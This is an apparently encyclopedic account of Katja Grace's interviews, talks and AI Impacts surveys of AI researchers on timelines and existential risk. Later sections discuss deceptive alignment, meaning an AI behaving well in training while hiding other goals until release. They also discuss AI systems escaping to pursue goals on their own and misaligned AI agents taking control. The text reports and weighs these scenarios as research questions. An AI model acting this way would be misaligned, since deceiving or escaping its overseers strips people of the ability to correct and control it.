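# Katja Grace's interviews, podcasts and talks on AI risk and surveys of AI researchers

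## Who Katja Grace is and where she has spoken about AI

Katja Grace researches how advanced artificial intelligence may develop and affect the world. She co-founded AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, and leads its surveys of AI researchers, in which people who publish in the field predict when machines will outperform human workers and how well or badly things will go afterwards. Grace herself also argues that AI poses an existential risk and that people should think seriously about slowing its development.

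Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. In *Will AI end everything?* (2023), a talk at an effective altruism conference, Grace separates the question of whether AI will kill everyone from the question of who gets to shape the long-term future, and says the second interests her more. She would still consider it a disaster if people survived but AI systems held control.

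### AI Impacts and its method

*How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an episode of the podcast from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, outlines Grace's career. She took a science degree at the Australian National University, with a thesis on anthropic reasoning (what observers can infer from their own existence) under the philosopher David Chalmers. She then began a doctorate in philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University and left it to work on forecasting AI.

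Grace's interest in AI risk dates to her first visit to the United States in 2008, when Anna Salamon, who was already worried about it, urged her to drop what she was doing and work on it. Grace told her Oakland audience in 2023 that she wasn't convinced at the time but said she would think about it, and had been thinking about it since. She turned to forecasting in particular around 2014.

At the time of the 2018 interview, AI Impacts was about three years old and had the equivalent of two full-time staff. In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a 2023 interview, Grace described AI Impacts as a project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that works on AI risk, but "pretty separate" from the institute.

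AI Impacts starts from questions nobody can answer directly, such as whether AI will destroy the future of humanity and whether it will arrive abruptly or gradually. The staff break each question into smaller ones until they reach something a researcher can find out. For example, whether AI will advance in a sudden jump depends partly on how often any technology does. One of the many cases that bear on this is the cotton gin, so AI Impacts has studied whether Eli Whitney's was much better than the gins before it. In 2018 Grace's colleague Tegan McCaslin was working out how smart pigeons are, and Grace admitted on air that she had forgotten which larger question this served.

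The group measures the size of a jump by how many years of progress it equals at the earlier rate. Grace said in 2018 that nuclear weapons were a jump of about six thousand years in explosives. The next largest jump the group had found was high-temperature superconductors, at perhaps a hundred years. She noted that both came from discovering something new in nature. People who expect AI to jump usually have a different reason, such as that AI is an algorithm and the right one may be simple. In that case, the relevant question is whether algorithms tend to improve in jumps.

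Grace uses chess to show why it is worth checking the common claim that AI systems slowly reach mediocre human ability at a task and then quickly surpass the best humans. She told Filan, in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, that chess programs were at roughly amateur level from early on and took something like fifty years to become superhuman. She added that she had not gone through all such cases systematically. The record of past technologies is a poor guide if AI differs from them in the way that matters, and Grace treats that possibility as one more thing to look into. She says the group leans toward historical research partly because her background is in human ecology and philosophy, and she feels less equipped to run projects deep inside machine learning.

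Grace prefers results that other people can use whatever their wider views, such as a fact about cotton gins or a list of arguments with the replies to each. A researcher's overall verdict is harder for a stranger to trust. The group's web pages therefore open with a takeaway and put the support for it underneath. She concedes that the small findings are hard for outsiders to use unless they are working on the big questions themselves.

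Her own essays are more argumentative. She blogs at *World Spirit Sock Puppet* and on the AI Impacts blog, where "Let's think about slowing down AI" appeared in December 2022 and "Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk", written with Nathan Young, in August 2024. Between the two, she wrote in TIME that AI is not an arms race. She has also published "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case", which lists many possible holes in the argument for a danger she takes seriously. She told Hear This Idea that the post was part of an effort of more than ten years to work out what the arguments are and whether they are any good. She thought others had by then laid out the case for worry more carefully than she had, but said "there's more being disagreeable to be done".

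### The surveys

Grace became known outside this circle for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. She has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she wrote in October 2025. The figures she discusses in her interviews come from the first three surveys. In the *FAQ*, she described the results of the fourth as "coming soon".

In 2016 the team wrote to researchers with papers at the 2015 editions of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Grace recalls that about 20 percent replied. She and four co-authors published the results in 2017 as "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" For the 2022 survey, which ran from 12 June to 3 August, the team invited half of the researchers with papers at the same two conferences and received 738 responses. Grace put the response rate at roughly 15 percent in *Katja Grace on Slowing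 Down AI*, a set of highlights from her conversation with the podcaster Michael Trazzi.

The third wave, from 5 to 24 October 2023, was much larger, covering six publication venues instead of two and drawing 2,778 responses. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they believe it was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. They released the results in January 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of the two earlier waves, so readers can compare answers from before and after the launch of ChatGPT.

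Each respondent saw a random subset of the questions, which kept the survey short. The team also worded the same question differently for different people to look for framing effects, which are changes in an answer caused by the wording alone. For example, half of the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would arrive by a certain year, and the other half gave the year by which it would have a certain probability of arriving. Grace told Filan that the 2016 invitations avoided revealing that the survey concerned safety and the long-term future, so that respondents would not be mainly people with strong views on those subjects.

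The surveys define high-level machine intelligence as existing once unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. They are also told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the milestone could arrive well before any employer replaces workers with machines.

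Full automation of labor applies the same idea to jobs. An occupation is fully automatable when machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labor arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. This question is asked differently. Respondents first estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, then do the same for an occupation they expect to be among the last. Grace and colleagues regard the two milestones as quite similar, since jobs consist of tasks, but their respondents put them decades apart.

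Grace recalled in the Wiblin and Harris interview that the team spent about half a day on how to define "human-level AI". The phrase leaves unclear whether a machine counts if it matches a person but costs a billion dollars an hour, or whether it needs a body for physical work. Earlier surveys had also not specified whether the standard was an average human, who cannot do AI research, or a skilled one. The published definition explicitly covers cost. Grace remembered the skill standard as the best human at each task, but the text used in the later waves refers only to human workers.

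Grace told Pillay (2024), in the TIME profile *Katja Grace*, that she does not enjoy running the survey. She keeps running it because people who judge the field by "the loudest five AI researchers on Twitter" get quite a different picture of it.

### A growing public role

The first survey drew heavy coverage, including from the BBC, *Newsweek* and *New Scientist*. Altmetric, a service that tracks attention to research, ranked the 2017 paper the 16th most discussed in the world that year and counted 137 news stories about it, according to *Media*, the press page of Grace's website. That attention led to the early long interviews, in which Wiblin and Filan both spent much of their time on the paper's findings and whether to believe them.

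From 2022, Grace's interviews and talks covered a wider range of subjects. When she spoke to Trazzi, she was working on a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had given reasons against slowing AI down, and she published a long essay on the question three months later. Her conference talk, which came next, was mostly a guide to making one's own estimate of the danger. She reported that the most common feedback was that it helped people feel they could think about the matter themselves instead of deferring to others. By the time of the Hear This Idea interview, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had published its open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and the hosts asked her about it.

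In 2023, Vox published "Katja Grace wants you to stop thinking of AI as an arms race" and named her to its Future Perfect 50 list. By then, a UK government discussion paper, *The Economist* and *NBC Nightly News* had all mentioned the 2022 survey.

The third survey led to several podcast appearances in 2024. Future of Life Institute's *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers* (2024) went well beyond the survey, covering arms races, intelligence explosions and what to do. The Cognitive Revolution's *Surveying 2,700+ AI Researchers on the Industry's Future with Katja Grace* focused more on the survey's method and its implications for policymakers and industry. The AGI Show's *AI researchers expect AGI sooner w/ Katja Grace* (2024) lasted 80 minutes and covered how she got into forecasting, while the London Futurists' *AI Impacts Survey* lasted 34 minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Katja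 Grace on the AI Impacts survey* also covered the case for slowing down and the state of the online safety debate. In September 2024, TIME named Grace to its TIME100 AI list of influential people in the field.

In 2026 the journalist Ben Bradford presented Grace's argument about AI risk in an episode of *Are We Doomed?*, his weekly podcast on threats to humanity, from asteroids to supervolcanoes. Texas Public Radio announced the series in *A new NPR Network podcast asks the big question* (2026). In *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, Grace (2026) wrote that Bradford had made "a podcast version of my case" and that she was thrilled with it. She had long meant to write a short account of her own but kept putting it off. The episode also features Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute on what to do about the risk.

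The table lists these appearances. Several of the dates come from *Katja Grace*, TYPE III AUDIO's catalogue of her recordings. The catalogue also includes her May 2022 conversation with Spencer Greenberg on *Clearer Thinking*, though the episode's title does not mention AI.

| Date | Appearance | Main subject | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 August 2018 | 80,000 Hours, with Wiblin and Harris | Expert forecasts and better ways to predict AI | Full transcript |
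| July 2021 | AXRP, with Filan | AI Impacts' research, the 2016 survey, arguments about catastrophe | Full transcript |
| 16 September 2022 | The Inside View, with Michael Trazzi | The 2022 survey and slowing down AI | Full transcript and highlights |
| 2023 (audio 7 April) | EA Global Bay Area, Oakland | How to estimate the risk | Full transcript, with video |
| 10 June 2023 | Hear This Idea | Counterarguments on risk; the case for delay | Full transcript |
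| 2024 | The Cognitive Revolution | The 2023 survey | Show notes |
| 14 March 2024 | Future of Life Institute podcast | The 2023 survey, discontinuous progress, reducing risk | Show notes with timestamps |
| 18 June 2024 | The AGI Show | The 2023 survey and her career | Show notes |
| 2024 | London Futurists | Implications of the 2023 survey | Show notes |
| 2024 | Consistently Candid, with Hastings-Woodhouse | The survey, slowing down, arguments on both sides | Show notes |
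| Series began 28 April 2026 | *Are We Doomed?*, by Ben Bradford | Her case that AI is an existential risk | Grace's post about the episode |

All five full transcripts predate the third survey, so the only printed sources for Grace's views on the 2023 results are her articles and quotations in the press.

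## What she says the surveys show and how far to trust them

Grace gives little weight to the dates AI researchers predict, and more to how many of them think AI could end in catastrophe. In August 2018, 80,000 Hours hosts Wiblin and Harris introduced the 2016 survey results mainly as a list of dates by which AI would outperform people: 2027 for driving trucks, 2031 for retail work, 2049 for writing bestsellers and 2053 for surgery. Grace told them that such answers were "a small amount of evidence" and that nobody should adopt them as a main guess.

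Her first reason is that respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be wrong. Their average could still be accurate, since the average of a crowd's guesses at the number of jellybeans in a jar is often closer than the individual guesses. Before the survey, she thought it was an open question whether this would also hold for predictions of AI dates, but afterwards she thought the results had more or less shown that it didn't.

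She still found the dates useful in two ways. Researchers might not know which decade to expect human-level AI, but she thought they would notice if it were five years away, so many answers around fifty years are some evidence against it arriving in three. Publishing the answers also shows researchers what their colleagues think, and many had assumed that the typical researcher agreed with them.

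She trusts researchers more on whether a described danger is realistic for the systems they build, because that is closer to their expertise. In 2021 she told Filan it was "pretty wild" that the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. Filan pointed out that researchers also gave a high probability to extremely good outcomes. She accepted that, but said the answers showed how much was at stake and gave more support for trying to steer the result than she had expected.

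### How the wording moves the dates

Grace told Filan that the inconsistency of the answers deserved to be a headline finding. In 2016 the forecast for high-level machine intelligence, which concerns all tasks, reached even odds after 45 years, or about 2061. For full automation of labor, which concerns all occupations, it took about 120 years, or 2136. (An appendix to the 2023 paper has 2138.)

Grace isn't sure why the gap between two such similar milestones is so wide. People asked about "tasks" may picture things that take five minutes, whereas those given the occupations question are first asked about jobs such as surgeon and shop assistant. She credits an AI researcher the team interviewed beforehand with predicting the gap. He thought people took "human level" to mean a person with no particular skills, and he suggested adding the occupations question to show this. Grace and her colleagues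 add that only respondents given the tasks question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The answers also depend on whether the question supplies the year or the probability. People asked when a milestone will have a 50 percent chance of being reached give earlier dates than people asked how likely it is by a given year. In 2023 high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away by the first method and 34 by the second. Grace guesses that people like to give low probabilities when they can. If the question supplies a high probability, they have to name a year, and the year 3000 feels like a silly answer. Earlier surveys had mostly asked about tasks and supplied the probability, which gives the earliest dates of the four combinations the team tried.

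The published dates blend both versions. Each respondent supplies three pairs of years and probabilities, and the team fits a gamma distribution to them, a smooth curve that rises from zero towards certainty. If Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the milestone has arrived by year t, the group forecast is the plain average:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50 percent. It need not be a year that any typical respondent would name.

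Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In 2016, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia put high-level machine intelligence 30 years away, while those with degrees from North America put it 74 years away. Grace offered Wiblin some tentative explanations, such as different norms about how optimistic a researcher may sound, or AI going well in China. She told Filan that people with little contact with the thing they are estimating probably fall back on their culture.

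This weakens the jellybean defence, which works only if errors are roughly independent. Wiblin argued that if everyone in a region reads the same things, asking more of them adds little, and the weight each region gets in the average is arbitrary. Grace agreed and said the team had no good way to deal with it. The regional difference appeared again in 2022 and 2023. In the latest wave, respondents educated in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than everyone else combined, though this comparison differs from the 2016 one.

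### The 2023 results

The 2,778 respondents in 2023 gave earlier dates than their predecessors on both of the big questions.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of the same | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Even chance of full automation of labor | 2136 or 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| 10% chance of the same | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
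| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The tasks date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then came 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. The wider range of venues doesn't explain the drop, because respondents from the two original conferences answered much like the rest. The occupations date moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, which makes it hard to plan around. Not all the forecasts have moved earlier since 2016. Respondents in 2023 expected 15 of the 18 narrower tasks covered by all three waves to happen later than the 2016 group had.

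Most respondents (68 percent) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists (48 percent) still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes, for which the survey's example is human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good outcomes. Of the eleven possible harms respondents rated, the spread of false information was the most common concern, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

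Grace discussed these results in several 2024 interviews. Future of Life Institute's notes list segments on the extinction predictions, the risks that respondents agree on most, and whether "high hopes and dire concerns" go together. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the hosts mainly highlight that the expected dates moved one to five decades earlier. In the description of *AI researchers expect AGI sooner w/ Katja Grace*, the host promises an explanation of "why we can be confident in its results". That is bolder than the paper, in which Grace and her co-authors write that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

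### Five percent, or half of researchers

Journalists have drawn very different headlines from these answers. To see how, suppose five researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 30 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 percent, but the mean is 9.2 percent because the last answer pulls it up. Two of the five, or 40 percent, give at least a 10 percent chance. The real 2023 figures are very close to these, with a median of 5 percent, a mean of 9 percent and 38 percent of respondents giving at least a 10 percent chance.

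"Researchers put the risk at 5 percent" and "more than a third of researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more" are both accurate. The first reports the median, which doesn't show how many researchers are far more worried. The second reports the share above a threshold, which doesn't show how many answered zero and depends on the threshold the writer chooses. With a threshold of 5 percent, the share rises to 58 percent.

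Grace's press page, *Media*, lists headlines that report the survey's median answer in different ways. In 2024 *Business Insider* wrote "There's only a 5% chance of AI making humans extinct", while *Gizmodo*, *Semafor* and *New Scientist* used the same number without "only". The word "only" is *Business Insider*'s judgement, whereas Grace said that 5 percent "seems unusual for a field". The headlines also present the median of a wide range of opinions as a single probability, as if the study had measured the risk itself.

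The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction, which circulated in 2023, fits the 2022 survey. In that survey, 48 percent gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 10 percent or more, or about 270 of the 559 people who answered. The median was still 5 percent, but the two results are closer than they look. Respondents favour round numbers, so the median would have risen to 10 percent if a couple more people in every hundred had answered 10 percent or higher. In the 2023 survey, the share on the same question fell to 38 percent, so "half" was too high unless the writer was using one of the questions that ask about extinction directly.

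In 2025, *The Times* ran an article titled "Experts predict AI will lead to the extinction of humanity". That would be wrong as a summary of what AI researchers think on any of Grace's figures, though she lists the article with general coverage of AI and not under a particular survey. Pillay (2024) wrote in an otherwise careful profile for TIME that the researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, but the figure was 70 percent.

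News coverage of the first survey was similarly split over dates. In 2017 Yahoo reported that AI would beat humans at everything in 45 years, while *The Register*, reporting on the same paper, told readers their jobs might go within 120 years.

### Who answers, and whether they can know

Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and those already worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. To guard against this, the team kept the invitations vague about the topic, as they had in 2016. They also tested a $50 reward on a pilot group, and offered it to everyone after the paid group responded much more often than an unpaid one. Recipients could still have guessed the topic, because the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys.

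They then compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69 percent of the overall rate. These gaps seem to have little effect on the risk figures. Academics and industry researchers had the same median of 5 percent, and 59 percent of highly cited researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents.

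Only about one respondent in ten had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so campaigners are unlikely to have filled the sample. But people who had thought more about the subject gave higher risks, with a median of 9 percent on the extinction questions against 5 percent for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues concede that thinking about the risk may raise people's estimates, or that worried people may think about it more. Comparing job titles and citation counts also can't show what the 85 percent who did not respond believe, so the checks make a large bias less likely but don't rule it out.

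Wording affects the risk answers less than the dates. The team put three versions of the extinction question to different people, and the medians were all 5 or 10 percent. The share of people who gave at least 10 percent was 47 percent when the question asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI advances, 41 percent when it added "within the next 100 years", and 51 percent when it specified that humans had failed to control the systems. The last result is odd because loss of control is only one way the first outcome could happen, so it can't be more probable. The difference is small enough that chance may explain some of it.

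Grace and her co-authors discuss a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when people first saw examples of low-probability events. Grace and her co-authors think AI researchers may be less easily swayed, given their expertise and training with numbers, but they didn't test this. In the same study, the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. It seems fair to conclude that most AI researchers who answer Grace's survey don't regard the risk of catastrophe as negligible, but the 5 percent figure deserves much less confidence.

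Grace largely accepts the objection that AI researchers aren't forecasters. She told Filan her guess was that experts aren't very good at predicting progress in their own fields, and said her predictions about her own work are clearly worse than her other ones. The 2016 survey was also designed to take only about 12 minutes, and she thought it likely that people were "barely giving it any thought". The paper argues only that researchers' guesses belong alongside trend data, economic models and professional forecasts, because researchers know the technology and have watched it develop.

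### The forecasts against 2026

In 2018 Grace saw an advantage in the near-term questions because everyone would soon find out how accurate the forecasts were. She imagined us saying "Oh, dear" on learning that things expected in ten years had taken two.

Mathematics has come close to that. In the 2023 survey, researchers forecast when AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, could solve one with no further human input. Their combined forecast was a little later than the 2047 forecast for high-level machine intelligence. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder (May 2026) reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...". In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts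 with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026) in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...". The model mostly worked from a single prompt, Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) wrote in "New Math from OpenAI". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, followed in November, also with AI.

Respondents also thought it would be more than ten years before AI could carry out a machine learning study from a one-sentence question and write it up to the standard of a leading conference. In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier", OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that, on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed 46 percent without help, up from 23 percent in March. A whole study is a bigger job, but 2033 now looks late. Respondents gave even odds that AI could build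 a payment website from scratch by 2028. That forecast has held up better, since AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The mathematics result supports Grace's low opinion of the dates. It also counts against the one use of them she was fairly comfortable with, which relies on researchers noticing if something big is only a few years away. In October 2023 this milestone was less than three years away, but respondents as a group put it more than two decades away. Their forecasts varied widely, though, and some will have been close.

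The fourth survey, from 2024, could show whether researchers had begun to notice, but Grace's press page lists coverage of only the first three.

### What she would add to expert opinion

In 2018 Grace called the survey "kind of a weird thing for AI Impacts to do" and doubted that another would be the best way to inform the group's views. As she understood the research on forecasting, simple models and straight-line extrapolations tend to predict better than experts, so she preferred to collect the facts that those methods would use.

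One of her examples combines the price of computing with estimates of the brain's computing power. Past estimates differed by about ten orders of magnitude, partly because nobody knows what counts as a computation in a brain. AI Impacts instead measured communication, comparing the number of messages that pass between neurons with a benchmark for how fast a computer sends signals around a network. By that measure, a brain was roughly equal to one of the largest supercomputers of the time. Renting that much hardware cost between $5,000 and $200,000 an hour, against perhaps $100 for an expensive human. Allowing for the uncertainty, the group estimated a 30 percent chance that hardware equal to a brain was already as cheap as a human. Grace concluded that human-level AI could come soon unless software is the main obstacle.

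She would also extrapolate from researchers' experience instead of asking them for a date. Survey respondents estimate how far their subfield has come towards human-level performance since they joined it, an approach suggested by the economist Robin Hanson. If a subfield has covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the whole distance would take 25 years. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, close to respondents' direct estimate for tasks but far from their estimate for occupations. However, the method assumes a steady pace, and 60 percent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

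Past technologies offer evidence on whether AI might advance in a sudden jump. By 2021 AI Impacts had examined 38 trends and found ten clear cases in which a technology jumped ahead by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. Some famous inventions didn't qualify. Whitney's cotton gin was only a moderate jump, and American cotton production was already rising fast before it. Penicillin didn't obviously change the trend in syphilis deaths, because the previous treatment was already far better than the mercury and deliberate malaria infections doctors had once used.

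The group found its cases by asking people to suggest big jumps, so ten in 38 is not the rate for technology in general. Grace thinks jumps are uncommon but real, and that one is much less likely to happen at a particular point, such as just as AI reaches human level, than at some point. In her view, anyone who expects a jump there needs a specific reason, and she hadn't found the usual ones convincing.

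The best-known argument is the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research, which improves AI again. Survey respondents are split on it, and in both 2022 and 2023 the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. Grace objects that feedback loops are everywhere in the economy and "usually the world doesn't explode". The speed of a loop depends on how much progress each extra unit of research effort produces, and her impression was that many fields had been putting in more and more effort for steady returns. She told Wiblin in 2018 that she was working on a model of this. Three years later she told Filan that such a model might well show things getting much faster, but that she hadn't seen one yet.

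## How likely she thinks an AI catastrophe is, and why

In early 2023 Grace put the chance of AI destroying humanity's future at 19 percent, compared with 5 percent for the median researcher in her surveys. She shared the number at the end of her Oakland talk, *Will AI end everything?*, and told the audience not to give it much attention because she might change it the next day.

She wants people to make their own guess before considering anyone else's. If everyone defers to everyone else, a few early guesses can spread through a community without anybody checking them. She also thinks people who understand for themselves why something is a problem stay motivated more easily and find more to do about it. She still thinks anyone about to act on an estimate should listen to others and combine the answers. When people find the subject too abstract for this, Grace thinks the abstraction comes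 from how they are thinking rather than from the world, just as World War II would have seemed abstract in 1935.

### Counting cognitive labor

In its simplest form, the usual argument is that very smart AI will exist, it will have goals, those goals will be bad, and so the future will be bad. Grace thinks the conclusion doesn't follow, because even if some smart AI systems had bad goals, the rest of the world together might still win. The outcome depends on how much power those systems have compared with everyone else.

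Grace explains the risk in terms of cognitive labor, meaning useful thinking of any kind, from composing an email to adjusting a footstep. Humanity does about eight billion years of it every year. She treats it as a resource, like petrol, that people use to get what they want. It is now spread fairly evenly, because each person has one head's worth, sells some of it and keeps the rest. AI could add a vast new supply, and nobody knows who would get it. AI could also add new agents, by which she means systems that direct cognitive labor towards values of their own. Either change could be disruptive, but the combination scares her, because most of the new cognitive labor could go to agents with bad values.

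Grace had raised this idea a little earlier with van der Merwe and Stafforini, who interviewed her for the New Year 2023 issue of *Future Matters*, their newsletter on existential risk. She told them that the argument for AI risk needed to be "more quantitative in almost every part of it".

In the talk, she assumes that AI will eventually do far more thinking than people do, so she looks only at how the AI part divides up. She guesses that 28 percent of AI systems will be agents. They will have to spend some of their effort on the work people run them for, so she gives them control of half their own thinking. The other 72 percent are tools, like Google Maps, and she guesses that agents get control of 20 percent of the tools' thinking. Finally, she supposes that half of the agents' goals are bad. She gave only these inputs and the result, but the following reconstruction matches it:

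Share going to bad goals = (0.28 × 0.5 × 0.5) + (0.72 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.070 + 0.072 ≈ 14%

Half of the total comes from tools that agents have obtained, and that half depends on the 20 percent figure, which Grace told the audience was a guess. If that figure were 50 percent, the total would be 25 percent.

An average share of 14 percent of cognitive labor doesn't show how often bad goals get a larger share than good futures. For example, 20 percent might go towards good futures in each of ten possible worlds. If bad goals get 14 percent in every world, they never get the larger share. If they get 40 percent in three worlds and 3 percent in the other seven, their average is still about 14 percent, but they get the larger share in three of the ten worlds.

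After making her slides, Grace built a better model that allowed for this variation. She also added a guess at how much thinking goes towards good futures, since people put effort into many things. In this model, bad goals got more cognitive labor than good ones in 27 percent of worlds.

She then lowered the figure to 18 percent for two reasons. Agents with bad goals may want different things and get in each other's way. Power also comes from sources other than thinking, and AI systems may not gain it by being useful if people own them and keep what the systems earn. If disaster happens only in worlds where bad goals are ahead, the lower figure means people keep control in about a third of those worlds.

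The 18 percent is for one scenario, in which bad AI agents control the future. Grace chose that scenario because she thinks it is the main reason some people consider doom very likely. Her 19 percent, which she had settled on that morning, is for catastrophe by any route. She didn't go through the other routes, which account for only about one percentage point of that total.

### Whether AI systems will be agents

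The inputs are rough partly because Grace has doubts about every stage of the standard argument. She set out these doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) and in several interviews.

She agrees that companies have good reason to build agents, because handing over a goal is easier than pursuing it with tools. Agents could also appear by accident. Developers adjust a neural network until it gives the right answers, without knowing how it gets them, and a system that copies human behaviour may also learn to pursue goals.

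However, she thinks agency comes in degrees. A perfect agent would foresee every result of every action and always pick the best. A rock has no agency, and people are somewhere in between. Grace would start to worry about a system roughly as agentic as a person. She thinks commercial pressure pushes AI towards the middle of this range rather than towards perfect agency. For example, someone who hires a wedding planner wants help with flowers and music, and doesn't want the planner to fix the family's quarrels so that the seating plan works better.

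A reader of the transcript objected that people limit a wedding planner to the wedding only because they expect the planner to be bad at other things. If they knew the planner was also excellent with money and family problems, they would ask for something much broader, such as "just make my life better". Grace had partly allowed for this in the talk, saying things could be different if planners were known to be very good at such extra work. Her example therefore becomes less persuasive as AI systems become more capable and people trust them with more.

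Filan suggested that training might also produce agents because it searches through a huge number of possible networks for one that performs well, and agents may be the easiest to find. A program that considers every option and takes the best is much shorter than a full list of the right moves. Grace replied that considering every option takes time, so it can be better to build in what is already known and work out only the rest. She found his point plausible but hadn't given it much thought.

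She also told him she could imagine finding, in twenty years, that everyone had been confused about agency. Even sophisticated systems might be a bit like the sphex, a wasp known for its fixed routines, with increasingly elaborate responses that look more and more like planning. In that case, "every bit of extra agenty-ness takes effort to get", so sudden, extreme agency would be less likely. Moderate agency could still be dangerous, since people are only moderately agentic and have wiped out many other species.

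### Whether their goals will be bad

Grace said in Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds* that she feels most hopeful about this part of the argument. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, so a small mistake in describing human values could ruin the result. For example, leaving out boredom might produce a world that was good in other ways but unbearably repetitive.

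Grace doesn't expect modern AI to make that kind of mistake, which she compares to drawing a face and leaving out the nose. Image generators learn from examples and produce much better faces than she could draw or describe in words. An AI might similarly learn her values more accurately than she could write them down.

She also rejects the argument that an AI would probably end up with bad values because so many values are possible. There are also a great many ways to arrange metal, and people still make cars. Human values aren't a single precise set either, since each person's are vague and slightly different from everyone else's. Grace thinks she would probably quite like a future chosen by another person, so an AI's values could differ somewhat from hers and still lead to a good future.

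Critics of the comparison with faces point out that generated faces look right only because nobody asks for the most facelike image possible. Such images tend to look horrifying, and an AI that took its idea of human values to the extreme might go equally wrong. Grace wondered why anyone would use an AI that way when its ordinary output was closer to what they wanted. A Hear This Idea host suggested that a powerful system might escape and start maximising on its own, and she agreed that this would be concerning.

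Deceptive alignment is a harder problem for her view. Developers can see what a system does in training but not what it wants. Until its release, a system that wants to identify cats correctly would behave the same as one that wants something else but understands that people will keep running it if it identifies cats. Filan's example was a goal of playing nice until the year 2023 and then going wild. A deceptive AI might understand human values well, so its skill at learning them doesn't show that it shares them. Grace told Filan that this seemed like "a real problem", and in the talk she called it an important argument that she didn't understand very well.

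She questions how the deception would work. In the usual story, the AI behaves well so that training doesn't destroy it, but training alters the system a little whether or not people like what it did. The AI would need to know which changes would be better for its own values, and that seems to require a detailed understanding of its own mind. She also noted that the language models of 2023 reasoned better when they wrote out their thoughts, so it would be hard for them to run a separate, hidden train of thought. She said this point applies only to similar systems.

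Grace also argues that many goals are too short-term to be alarming. She told her audience that she wanted a green card but had no plans to take over the world to get one, and that if she were smarter, she would find an even quicker way to get it. One objection is that systems with long-term goals will last longer and gather more resources, so they may be the ones still around in fifty years. Grace accepts that this would happen to some extent but asks how strong the effect is compared with everything else. Animals with long-term plans might survive better too, but there are many cows because people like to eat them. Her reply relies on people continuing to choose which AI systems exist.

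### Whether smarter systems would take over

Grace's main example here is corporations, which can do many things better than any individual and have different goals from humanity's, but haven't destroyed the world. She told van der Merwe and Stafforini that this shows superhuman ability and bad goals aren't enough to guarantee disaster, though it doesn't show that AI is safe, and that someone needs to work out how powerful the new agents would be. She told Hear This Idea that one possible reply to this argument is that corporations are destroying humanity very slowly and AI will speed them up.

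People will also have their own AI tools, including some for controlling dangerous systems. Using a tool is less efficient than having the same ability built in, but that may matter less than how much computing power each side gets. An AI that has to please people to keep running can't spend all its time plotting against them.

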